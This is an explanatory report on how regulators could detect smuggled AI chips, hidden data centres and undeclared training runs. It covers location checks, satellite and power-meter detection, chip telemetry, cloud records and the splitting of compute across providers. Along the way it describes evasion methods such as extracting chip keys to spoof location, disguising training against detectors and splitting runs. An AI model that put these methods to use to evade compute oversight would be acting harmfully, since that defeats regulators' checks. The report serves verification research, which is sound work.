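Epoch AI combined two calculations to estimate how many chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, including those that investigators missed. Its median estimate is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be roughly a third of China's total compute.

The first estimate starts from the alleged cases, discounts them for errors and for chips that never arrived, and divides by the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's median for that share is 25%. The 90% interval is 10% to 80% in the main text, but a note in the same study gives 60% as the upper end. Nobody has measured this rate for chips, so Epoch AI based its figure partly on the detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (33%). The resulting median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

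The second calculation starts from the Chinese grey market. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so vendors advertise and reporters can approach them. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times counted nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by their likely sales, then adds an allowance for chips that end users import without a broker. This gives a median of 700,000, with a wider range.

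Other estimates are similar in size. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement provides less support than independent estimates would, because ChinaTalk projected forward from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI took part of its method and inputs from CNAS.

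Chips smuggled abroad are in one respect harder to trace than chips kept at home. American investigators cannot search a warehouse in Shenzhen, whereas a domestic regulator with the right powers could demand sales records and inspect the premises. But an American developer that wants to stay unregistered can buy its chips openly, so prosecutors and customs officers have no reason to look at the sale.

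### Checking a chip's location with timed signals

A regulator could use timed exchanges with the chips, rather than paperwork, to help establish where they are. A server at a known location sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most about 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip.

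If a server in Singapore gets a correctly signed reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, since the chip might be far away or the network might be congested. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem more distant, but cannot make the signal travel faster. Repeating the test from several servers narrows the area.

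The method depends on the key staying inside the chip, and Scher and Thiergart identify key extraction as the main security problem. Someone who extracts the key can put it in another device near the server, and that device will respond while the real chip runs elsewhere. The test also gives only a general location. That makes it easier for companies to accept and is enough to show that a chip has left Malaysia, but it wouldn't tell an inspector which building to visit. If an owner disconnects a registered chip from the network, it won't respond at all, which at least gives the regulator a reason to ask the owner about it.

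Improving chip security takes time. Ansari cites an estimate that metering computation on the chip, a more ambitious idea, would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. Any feature that needs new hardware faces a similar delay because the old chips keep running. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a second processor alongside an existing chip could serve the same purpose, but someone would have to install it.

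In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require location verification for exported AI chips. A congressional committee has urged Congress to pass it, along with the STOP Shells Act and the Remote Access Security Act, which would tighten control over Chinese companies' use of cloud computing. These bills target foreign buyers, so they would not give an American regulator information about chips that a Texas developer buys from a Texas distributor.

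Nvidia has described software that can report where its chips are, but data-centre operators choose whether to install it. It could help a company worried about theft, but would do little to expose an owner who wants to hide. Compulsory tracking would meet political resistance. In August 2025, China accused Nvidia of building secret access into its chips (Schneier on Security, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). Foreign customers who share that suspicion may prefer a supplier whose chips can't be tracked this way.

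Physical inspection avoids most of these difficulties, but inspectors would still need to know where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart note that inspections could begin immediately, with no new technology, if governments agreed to let inspectors in.

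## Can a hidden data centre be found?

AI chips need a building with a large electricity supply and a way to get rid of heat. If sales records don't lead inspectors to that building, a regulator can search for it directly. The evidence suggests that a search would find most sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents if their owners hadn't tried to hide them, but a much smaller share of smaller sites. The thirty-person company has only 5,000 H100s, so it's uncertain whether a search would find it.

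### What a data centre looks like from outside

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, and at a large site much of the equipment that removes the heat stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to the group's mapping of AI data centres, lists three features that together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or a factory. Cooling units, which look like rectangles with fans on top, sit around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row beside it. A nearby substation connects the building to the grid. In the United States a substation usually looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it, but in China a building often covers it.

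Anyone can buy satellite pictures that show these features. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives a price of $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Most of the features are visible at 50 centimetres per pixel, but the small fans on some cooling units are visible only at 30 centimetres or better. At $15 per square kilometre, photographing all of Texas once (about 695,000 square kilometres) would cost around $10 million. A national government could afford that, but sharper pictures cost more, and people or software would still have to check them all.

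Scher and Thiergart suggest using infrared satellites to look for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because a data centre's chips and cooling run around the clock. They warn that data centres may be hard to tell from other industrial buildings, and doubt that satellites can tell an AI data centre from any other kind. Thermal cameras on drones get closer, and Epoch AI sometimes uses them to work out whether a site is running.

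Aircraft also give a closer view and can photograph a building from the side. Photographs from a specially commissioned flight exposed a breach of the rules at Colossus, the Memphis data centre of the AI company xAI. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but the photographs showed 35 by April 2025. Residents complained and xAI started removing the extra turbines. However, the site was already publicly known and in a country that allows such flights, while a foreign government can close its airspace.

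An electricity company often learns about a large data centre before it opens, because the owner has to ask for a connection. Memphis's utility published figures for Colossus showing 150 megawatts supplied and another 150 requested. Once a site is running, its meter readings also look unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a high, continuous load that varies little between day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use far less at night. The load still varies somewhat, since the average AI data centre draws 60–80% of its capacity, according to Epoch AI.

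Local governments hold another set of records. In the United States a data centre normally needs an air quality permit because its diesel generators pollute. The permit application lists the generators and their capacity, and often the address, the owner and the number of planned buildings. Many local governments publish these documents online, but others don't, and practice varies even more outside the United States. Owners also change their plans after filing.

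### Construction is the easiest stage to watch

A data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, and for much of that time the site changes visibly. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten metres per pixel, are sharp enough to show the land being cleared.

The Federation of American Scientists followed one such project in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from May 2024 shows fenced yards and storage units at the site, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project's start. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and in August the visible steelwork was still not quite finished. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but images like these can show when an owner's declarations don't match the site.

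Such images are less useful for spotting an undeclared project early. Nothing in the May 2024 image marked the site as a future data centre. Builders install the cooling equipment and substations near the end, so for much of the construction period an analyst would see only a large industrial building. If a developer moves into an existing building, there may be little construction to see.

Archives of old images partly make up for this. A regulator that becomes suspicious of a building in 2027 can use them to see when the cooling equipment arrived. Older images are also easier for outsiders to obtain than new ones.

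### From fans to chips

Epoch AI uses the cooling equipment to estimate how much computing a site can hold. It first works out the power available to the computers, which engineers call IT power:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The capacity of each cooling unit depends on its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit document implied.

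The method can also go badly wrong. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and first estimated the power at 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

An analyst can estimate the number of chips in a data centre by dividing its IT power by the power each chip needs, with an allowance for the rest of the server. This requires knowing the type of chip, which satellite images can't show. Epoch AI usually infers it from what the owner was buying at the time.

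Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia and estimates that it had 170 MW of IT power and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s by August 2026. The analysts concluded that buildings were operating because the images showed coloured smears from moving fan blades, water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. Only two of the campus's three zones had enough cooling to suggest AI work. This partly answers Scher and Thiergart's doubt, at least for a very large site. But Huawei had not hidden the campus, and the estimate of its compute also relies on company disclosures and a reported figure for how full the racks are.

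The Horinger figures work out at about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2, a newer site in Memphis and the largest known AI data centre, work out at about 0.84 kilowatts. A site with 10 MW of IT power could hold about 12,000 H100-equivalents at the Memphis ratio, but fewer than 5,000 at the Horinger ratio. The physical signs of a data centre depend on its power and heat rather than its computing capacity, so more efficient chips let a developer fit more compute into a site without making it easier to detect.

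### How much of the world Epoch AI has mapped

Epoch AI's map has grown quickly since the version that covered 15% of frontier AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the map covered 44% of global AI compute across 86 sites in September 2026, and the Methodology gives 46% on 3 December, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The newer figures measure coverage by computing capacity rather than by number of chips, so only part of the increase from 15% may reflect newly found sites.

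Epoch AI's map does not show how many data centres are hidden, because Epoch AI mostly finds sites through news, company announcements, social media and other databases, and only then turns to satellite images. In Mississippi, for example, a newspaper reported that Amazon had data centres in Madison County. Analysts then searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

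While searching satellite images of an Ohio business park for one of Meta's sites, the analysts also found sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. Still, the Federation of American Scientists considers such images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, in an article by someone who worked on Epoch AI's map.

The sites on the map are also very large. A later count from Epoch AI lists 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, an average of about 160 MW each. Epoch AI prioritises large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so the missing half of the world's compute may not be hard to find. Much of it is probably in sites that nobody has tried to map. Epoch AI warns that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute.

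### Where detection starts to fail

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how the signs of a data centre become weaker as the site gets smaller. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and removes the heat with rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks unusual.

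A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about 1 MW and needs only air-cooled chillers, the same long boxes that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have on their roofs. A site with 100 H100-equivalents draws about 100 kW and fits inside a 12-metre container, with air-conditioning units like those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 MW. This estimate is more than ten times the 10 MW figure, partly because it allows for network equipment and denser hardware. The last column of the table shows how long each site would take to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier.

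| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | How it looks from above, if nobody conceals it | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150–200 MW | Like 10,000, on a larger scale | Distinctive | 3 days |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly distinctive | 29 days |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital or hotel | 290 days |
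| 100 | About 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Nothing distinctive | 8 years |

A developer needs about 8,000 H100s to reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP within a year, which is close to the size below which satellites start to miss data centres. It needs only about 800 to reach the EU's threshold. Satellite searches are therefore much more useful for enforcing the American laws than the European one, even if the developer doesn't split the work between smaller sites.

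The case for a limit of 10,000 depends heavily on one experiment. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that judges whether a satellite image shows a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the four was a small university cluster.

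Four misses are very few from which to infer a size cutoff. None was between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the experiment provides no evidence about sites in that range, where the thirty-person company's site would probably be. Its 5,000 H100s would draw about 5 MW on Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, or 7.5 to 10 MW at Teague and colleagues' ratio, so the site might or might not have cooling towers.

The perfect score above 10 MW should also be treated with caution. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many sites it covers. If the classifier had found 30 out of 30, for example, it could still have a miss rate of one in ten, because a classifier with that miss rate would find all 30 about 4% of the time (0.9^30). There are probably exceptions above 10 MW too. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, according to Epoch AI, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's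 own AI chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 figure rests on a single open-research analysis. They argue that one study can show that detection at that scale is possible, but not establish the smallest detectable site. More effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research doesn't reflect.

### False alarms

A regulator searching a whole country also needs to know how often a method flags ordinary buildings, because they vastly outnumber hidden data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give this rate for the classifier.

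They cite an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim from 2023 that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. As an illustration, suppose that one hidden site sits among 1,325 candidates. A search method flags a hidden site 90% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of the others. These rates are invented, but they would be respectable for a real method. The method will flag about 66 ordinary sites, so the chance that any one flagged site is the hidden one is

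0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1,324 × 0.05) ≈ 1.3%.

Now suppose the regulator checks a second sign, such as electricity use, that is equally reliable and independent of the first. Only about three ordinary sites will show both signs, and the chance rises to

0.9² ÷ (0.9² + 1,324 × 0.05²) ≈ 20%.

A third such sign would bring it to about 80%. But requiring more signs also makes the regulator more likely to miss the hidden site, which shows all three only 73% of the time.

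Real signs are unlikely to be fully independent. Koopmanschap and Barten describe images and electricity records as independent channels, which is reasonable in that disguising a building does not hide its power use. But the same innocent building could trigger false alarms in both. A large refrigerated warehouse, for example, has a lot of cooling equipment and a flat load because it runs day and night. In practice, the second sign would therefore raise the chance to somewhat less than 20%.

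A list of declared sites would help more than a slightly better classifier. If inspectors had already accounted for 1,200 of the 1,325 candidates, each flagged site among the remaining 125 would have a 13% chance of being a hidden data centre, based on the first sign alone. This is a good reason to combine a search with the kind of chip registry discussed earlier.

How much the false alarms matter depends on how hard it is to visit a site. A domestic regulator with the right to enter buildings could inspect all 67 flagged sites within a few months. A government checking on a rival might have to negotiate every visit, and 66 false accusations could end the agreement. Even the domestic regulator would struggle with data centres below 10 MW. Pilz and Heim estimate that there are up to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, and with that many candidates the same method would produce about 1,500 false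 alarms.

### Cryptocurrency mines

Cryptocurrency mines offer a partial test of searching by electricity use. A mine is a building full of specialised chips that run day and night, so an electricity company's records for one look much like those for an AI data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 mining sites in the country, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW and up to 500 MW at a single site.

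The count suggests that a government can list very large computing loads when it tries. But the listed sites average 75 MW of capacity, and most owners had little reason to hide because mining is legal in the United States. The count is therefore weak evidence of whether a regulator could find a concealed site of 5 or 10 MW.

Mines can cause false alarms in a search for hidden data centres, as can aluminium smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories, which all run continuously. A utility's records can show that a customer is using a steady 10 MW, but an inspector would usually have to go inside to find out why. At 1 MW, supermarkets and cold stores can also be mistaken for data centres, and millions of customers in the United States use about 100 kW.

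### When the owner is trying to hide

Everything so far assumes that the owner does not try to hide the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if the owner does try, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents with full confidence, although a site with 100,000 would be difficult to hide. They stress that this part of their analysis is very uncertain.

An owner can keep a data centre's power use out of the utility's records by generating electricity on site, but a regulator that checks both permits and images would still have a good chance of noticing a large site in the United States. Gas turbines need an air quality permit, and their exhaust stacks are visible from above. The extra turbines in Memphis came to light because somebody photographed them.

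For underground sites, investigators can use sensors that pick up vibrations from fans and compressors. The sensors have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion, but investigators can't use them to search a whole country. Intercepting network traffic doesn't help much, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images and open sources only as supplements to six stronger methods of verification. Three rely on features built into chips or on devices attached to them, which requires knowing where the chips are. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. Detecting an undeclared site therefore depends heavily on intelligence agencies and on people who know about the site.

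### Could a data centre hide under the sea?

Teague and colleagues look at data centres on the seabed. Microsoft ran one off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. It was a sealed steel cylinder with 864 servers that used 240 kilowatts. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander now operates commercial seabed data centres off Hainan.

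A training cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 75 to 100 underwater cylinders of 2 MW each, and no independently verified underwater site has reached even 2 MW in one cylinder. Teague and colleagues find that power and cooling would be manageable, since existing undersea cables carry far more electricity than the cluster would need and the sea would take away the heat.

Repairs would be the main problem for a data centre hidden on the seabed. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. To fix many faults, somebody has to unplug, clean or replace a part, which is hard to do inside a sealed cylinder underwater. A government could install a lot of spare equipment instead,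 but the run would cost much more and take much longer.

Satellites would probably not find an underwater data centre once it was running. In most open coastal water, it would warm the surface by less than the natural variation in temperature, and neither cameras nor radar can detect a cylinder 35 metres down. In calm, sheltered water, the surface could warm by 0.7 °C or more, which a satellite might pick up. Underwater microphones could detect the hum of the transformers, but probably only from 5 to 20 kilometres away, so they would usually have to be inside the host country's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency, so investigators would still need sonar images to confirm the source.

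Construction would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the power cables this project would need. Most commercial ships broadcast their positions, and a regulator could use radar satellites to look for those that have stopped broadcasting. Few shipyards can build the steel cylinders, and analysts already watch shipyards by satellite. Repairs would keep bringing ships back to the same spot.

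Teague and colleagues conclude that only a well-resourced government that cared more about secrecy than cost would try to hide a data centre at sea. They think a government evading a treaty would be more likely to use a site underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building, mainly because it is far easier to build and maintain. A site on land may be easier to detect once it is running, but building it would attract much less attention than a fleet of cable ships.

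## Can unreported training be recognised inside a known data centre?

A developer can also train an unreported model in a data centre the regulator already knows about, either on rented chips or at a site declared for serving users. In tests on real chips, researchers could tell training from other work about 97% of the time without reading code or data. The evidence for whole data centres comes from simulations and is weaker.

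### How training differs from serving users

Inference means running a finished model to answer users' requests, with each input passing through the model once in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, and an optimiser update, which makes the changes. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*.

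Training also makes power use rise and fall in a regular cycle. In a large run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results before starting the next step. Their power use falls by about 30% during the exchange, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Inference doesn't produce this pattern, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

Training and inference also produce different network traffic. After each training step, the chips usually exchange about as much data as the whole model contains, mostly within the building, whereas an inference service constantly receives requests from outside and sends back answers. Training a frontier model typically takes about 100 days, according to *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026), and occupies a large block of chips throughout.

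### A power meter on the building

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a regulator could find the once-a-second rhythm with its own meter on a data centre's power supply. They had no measurements from a real data centre, so they simulated one. In some simulations, a training run used 90% of the AI power and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. In the others, an inference service replaced the main training run.

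The rhythm of a real run drifts, because one slow or overheated chip holds up all the others. A test that looks for a single fixed frequency soon loses it. The study uses Viterbi tracking, a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow a drifting tone:

1. The software divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame it measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
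2. It compares each frequency with the typical strength in the same frame. The logarithm of that ratio is the contrast.
3. It finds the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each. The path earns the contrast at every frequency it visits and loses one point for each step of 0.0625 cycles a second that it moves between frames.
4. It divides the path's total by 36 and raises an alarm if the result is above a threshold.

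The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of the simulated inference windows caused a false alarm. The tracker detected every undisguised training run with mild or moderate drift and 96% of those with the most extreme drift. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98% of runs with no drift, but only 23% at a level of drift where the tracker still detected every run.

A 1% false-alarm rate is too high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so an honest data centre would set off about three false alarms a day. For longer periods, the study combines the windows into a running test. It calculates *p*, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated inference windows that score at least as high as the new one, and converts it into a factor of

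1 ÷ (2√*p*).

The software multiplies these factors together as the windows arrive and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window that only 1% of inference windows would match has a factor of 5, so five in a row are enough to trigger the alarm (5^5 = 3,125). An unremarkable window has a factor below 1 and lowers the product. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, this test raised three false alarms.

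The researchers also simulated operators who knew how the detector worked and changed their training to avoid it. Most of their attempts failed. The most effective disguise hid 73% of individual windows, but the running test still flagged 44% of the disguised runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Nearly all the rest would have escaped detection however long the monitoring continued. A developer using this disguise would also need 93% more compute to reach the same result. The researchers measured that increase on a model with only 30 million parameters, so it could be quite different for a frontier model.

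The meter can be fairly simple, but it has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection falls to 33%. An ordinary billing meter would be useless because it typically records consumption every 15 minutes. The regulator also has to place the meter carefully. Some data centres have equipment that smooths their demand to protect the grid, and the rhythm may be visible only on the chips' side of that equipment.

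A more basic limitation is that the test detects a repeating cycle in the load, whether or not training causes it. The researchers tried five other loads with a similar cycle, including a non-AI program and inference requests that arrived in regular pulses. Even a more complex classifier, which combined the tracker's score with other features, mistook each of them for training at least 97% of the time. The threshold also depends on the researchers' model of inference, which they have not checked against measurements, so the 1% false-alarm rate may not hold in a real building until somebody recalibrates the detector there.

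The method works better at a site that one operator has declared for inference than at a shared cloud data centre. If the thirty-person company rented 5,000 chips in a building with 100,000, its run would account for about 5% of the power, far less than the 90% in the main simulations. A regulator would need readings from closer to the company's machines.

### Sensors on the chips

Nvidia's chips already report signals such as power use, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these signals once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, and trained a classifier to separate training from everything else. It was right 98.2% of the time, detecting 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging about 3% of the other work.

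They then spent five rounds trying to fool the classifier and retraining it on each new disguise. It always recognised disguises it had seen before. Against the hardest unfamiliar ones, whose designers had studied its previous version, it was right 43–87% of the time. When training used several chips at once, as any large run must, it detected at least 99.6% of cases.

These results depend on the readings being genuine. A cloud customer normally controls its own programs but not the underlying machine, so the provider can trust the chip's readings. A company that owns its machines controls all the software and could report false readings. Preventing this would require tamper-resistant hardware that does not yet exist.

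An inspector can avoid that problem by measuring a chip from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. Their classifier used five-second recordings to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not been trained on. The optimiser update was the clearest sign of training. The researchers have not shown that the method works on other chips, and inspectors would need physical access and probably a continuous presence on site. A later paper, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), examines short episodes of training hidden within declared inference, which is closer to what a regulator would face.

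| Study | Sensor | Evidence | Main result | Detection of the hardest disguises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Meter on the building's supply | Simulation | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected, 1% false alarms per window | 27% per window, 87% over a day |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Sensors built into the chips | 1,404 runs on nine chip types | 98.2% accuracy, 3% false positives | 43–87% |
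| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip's power cable | 1,610 recordings from one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |

The last figure in the table is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers designed the added rule to catch that particular disguise.

### How much hidden work could a meter rule out?

Recognising that a data centre is training a model does not show whether the run is large enough to cross a legal threshold. The site may also have permission to train small models, and training these produces the same rhythm as training large ones. A regulator could try to resolve this by comparing the electricity the site used with the amount its declared work required. Undeclared work may explain any excess.

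Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much computation could escape such a check. The difficulty is that an arithmetic operation has no fixed energy cost. On the Nvidia A100 they tested, an operation in one common 16-bit format took anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and the cheapest operation they measured took only 0.51. The largest amount of hidden work is then

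(uncertainty about the declared work's energy + uncertainty about overheads) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation,

or whatever fits into the machine's spare time, if that is less. In the worst case this comes to 1.16 times everything the machine could have done in the declared format. It can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. That is an upper bound, and real schedules may not reach it, but in experiments the researchers did hide work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity.

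The bound falls to 0.059 if inspectors can rerun the declared work on their own chips, know how fast the original chips ran, and can assume that hidden work resembles the AI models in the study. There is not yet a deployable way to establish the original chips' speed without relying on the operator, and the bound stays near 1 if that speed is unknown.

Even if the 0.059 figure carried over to H100s, a site with 10,000 of them could hide 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, in about 200 days. Hiding 10^26, the American threshold, would take more than five years. Energy accounting might therefore one day help regulators in California or New York, but it would not be precise enough for the EU's.

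### What a cloud provider already knows

A provider that rents out machines can measure their use directly. To bill customers and maintain its equipment, it records the number and type of chips each customer has, how long they run, how they are connected, how much power they draw and how much data enters and leaves. Some providers also record how busy each chip is. None of this requires reading a customer's code, data or training settings. Ansari rates monitoring through such records as deployable now.

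The number of chips used and the hours they ran are enough to estimate roughly how large a training run could have been. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, one H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for providers to keep a running total for each customer and send a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. The thirty-person company, with 5,000 chips running day and night, would pass 10% of the EU's threshold in six days.

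A warning would show only that the company could be training a large model, because an inference service can use just as many chip-hours. To tell the two apart, the provider could run a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's on the chips' readings, or ask the company. If the company owned its chips, no provider would have any records to check.

### Checking who the customer is

A running total works only if the provider knows which accounts belong to the same customer. Proposed identity checks are based on "know your customer" rules in banking, which require a bank to establish who is behind an account. Before renting out a large number of chips, the provider would verify the customer's legal identity, ultimate owners, key staff and the purpose of the work. It would then link accounts that share an owner. Providers already hold names, billing addresses, card details and internet addresses,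 which can help reveal such links.

The United States came close to requiring such checks for foreign customers. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, called for American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule in January 2024 but had not finalised it when President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Any final rule would have to be based on a January 2021 order about malicious cyber activity.

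The proposal would have done little to find the hypothetical company in Texas, since it covered only foreign customers. Biden's order also required reporting of clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. The company's 5,000 chips peak at about a twentieth of that.

### Adding up a job split into pieces

A developer might divide one large training run into smaller jobs, each below the reporting threshold, and place them with different providers. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the banking term for splitting a large transaction to avoid a report.

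In the first, each provider checks its jobs against limits on total computation, computation per second and the speed of the links between machines. A job counts as training if it exceeds all three limits or if the customer declares it as training, and as "potentially training" if it exceeds only one or two. The limit for total computation is set far below the legal threshold, for example at 10^24 operations when the threshold is 10^26, so that it still catches the pieces of a divided run.

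In the second stage, software groups each customer's suspect jobs and adds up the computation used by those that ran one after another, or that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the total exceeds the legal threshold, an inspector takes a closer look. The software also flags any combination of jobs fast enough to train a frontier model within three or four years. A developer could avoid this second flag by training more slowly, but Seferis and Fist accept that gap because they expect the model would be out of date by the time it was finished.

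Suppose the thirty-person company divides its 2 × 10^25 operations equally among three providers. Each provider sees about 7 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold, and has no reason to report them. Only someone with all three records can calculate the total, so the method needs providers to share information about large jobs with each other or with a central authority. Seferis and Fist expect fewer than ten providers to be capable of frontier training, which would make sharing practical, but so far it is only partly in place. They think the main obstacle is political, because providers in the United States, Europe and China answer to different governments.

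Seferis and Fist support their method with arguments rather than measurements. They consider every way they can think of to divide a training run, and conclude that the method would catch all but one, in which the pieces hardly need to communicate. Whether training this way is practical depends on progress in distributed training.

Seferis and Fist have not tested their method on real cloud records, and its false-alarm rate could be high. A popular chatbot easily exceeds the limit for total computation, so the first stage would label it "potentially training" and the second would send it to an inspector. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections in order to miss fewer training runs, and argue that few customers are large enough to need one. That is reasonable for a threshold of 10^26, but at 10^25 many more customers would be large enough. A classifier that separates training from inference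 would rule out most of them, and Rahman and Tajdari present theirs as the missing part of this method.

### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Cloud customers have good reason to object to this, because how many chips a company is using, and for how long, can reveal when it will release its next model. Several large cloud providers develop AI models themselves, so sharing records between providers could pass that information to a competitor. Sending the records only to a regulator, with a customer number in place of a name, would reduce the risk. The regulator would still need a way to look up the name when a customer's total crossed the threshold.

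Physical measurements can indirectly expose confidential information. Rahman and Tajdari describe their method as privacy-preserving because the sensors never access the model, its data or its code. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments that recovered a model's design and weights from similar signals, and others that reconstructed users' text. A probe that takes ten million readings a second from a single chip could plausibly expose trade secrets. Where it works, a meter that takes two readings a second from a whole building is preferable in this respect because it should reveal far less.

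Baker and colleagues propose keeping the measurements confidential. Both sides would vet the equipment, secure computers would analyse the data, and inspectors would learn only whether the site's activity matched its declaration. The proposal would also limit monitoring to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. This limit would exclude ordinary customers, but also some smaller projects that cross the EU's threshold.

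Even when measurement is confidential, an alarm leads to an intrusive investigation. Somebody has to establish what the job was, perhaps by questioning the customer or rerunning its code. If a classifier wrongly flags 3% of other work, some innocent customers will be investigated, so the regulator will need rules about what its inspectors may see and keep.

Reading the chips' built-in sensors does not measurably slow the chips, whereas a more detailed monitoring tool that Rahman and Tajdari use for comparison adds 12 to 53 times the original running time. A building needs only a few power meters, but fitting a probe to each of 5,000 chips and keeping inspectors on site would cost much more. If inspectors also have to rerun declared work, Baker and colleagues expect the inspectors to need separate secure clusters, and the regulator or the companies would have to pay for those clusters.

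## What if the training is small, or spread over many sites?

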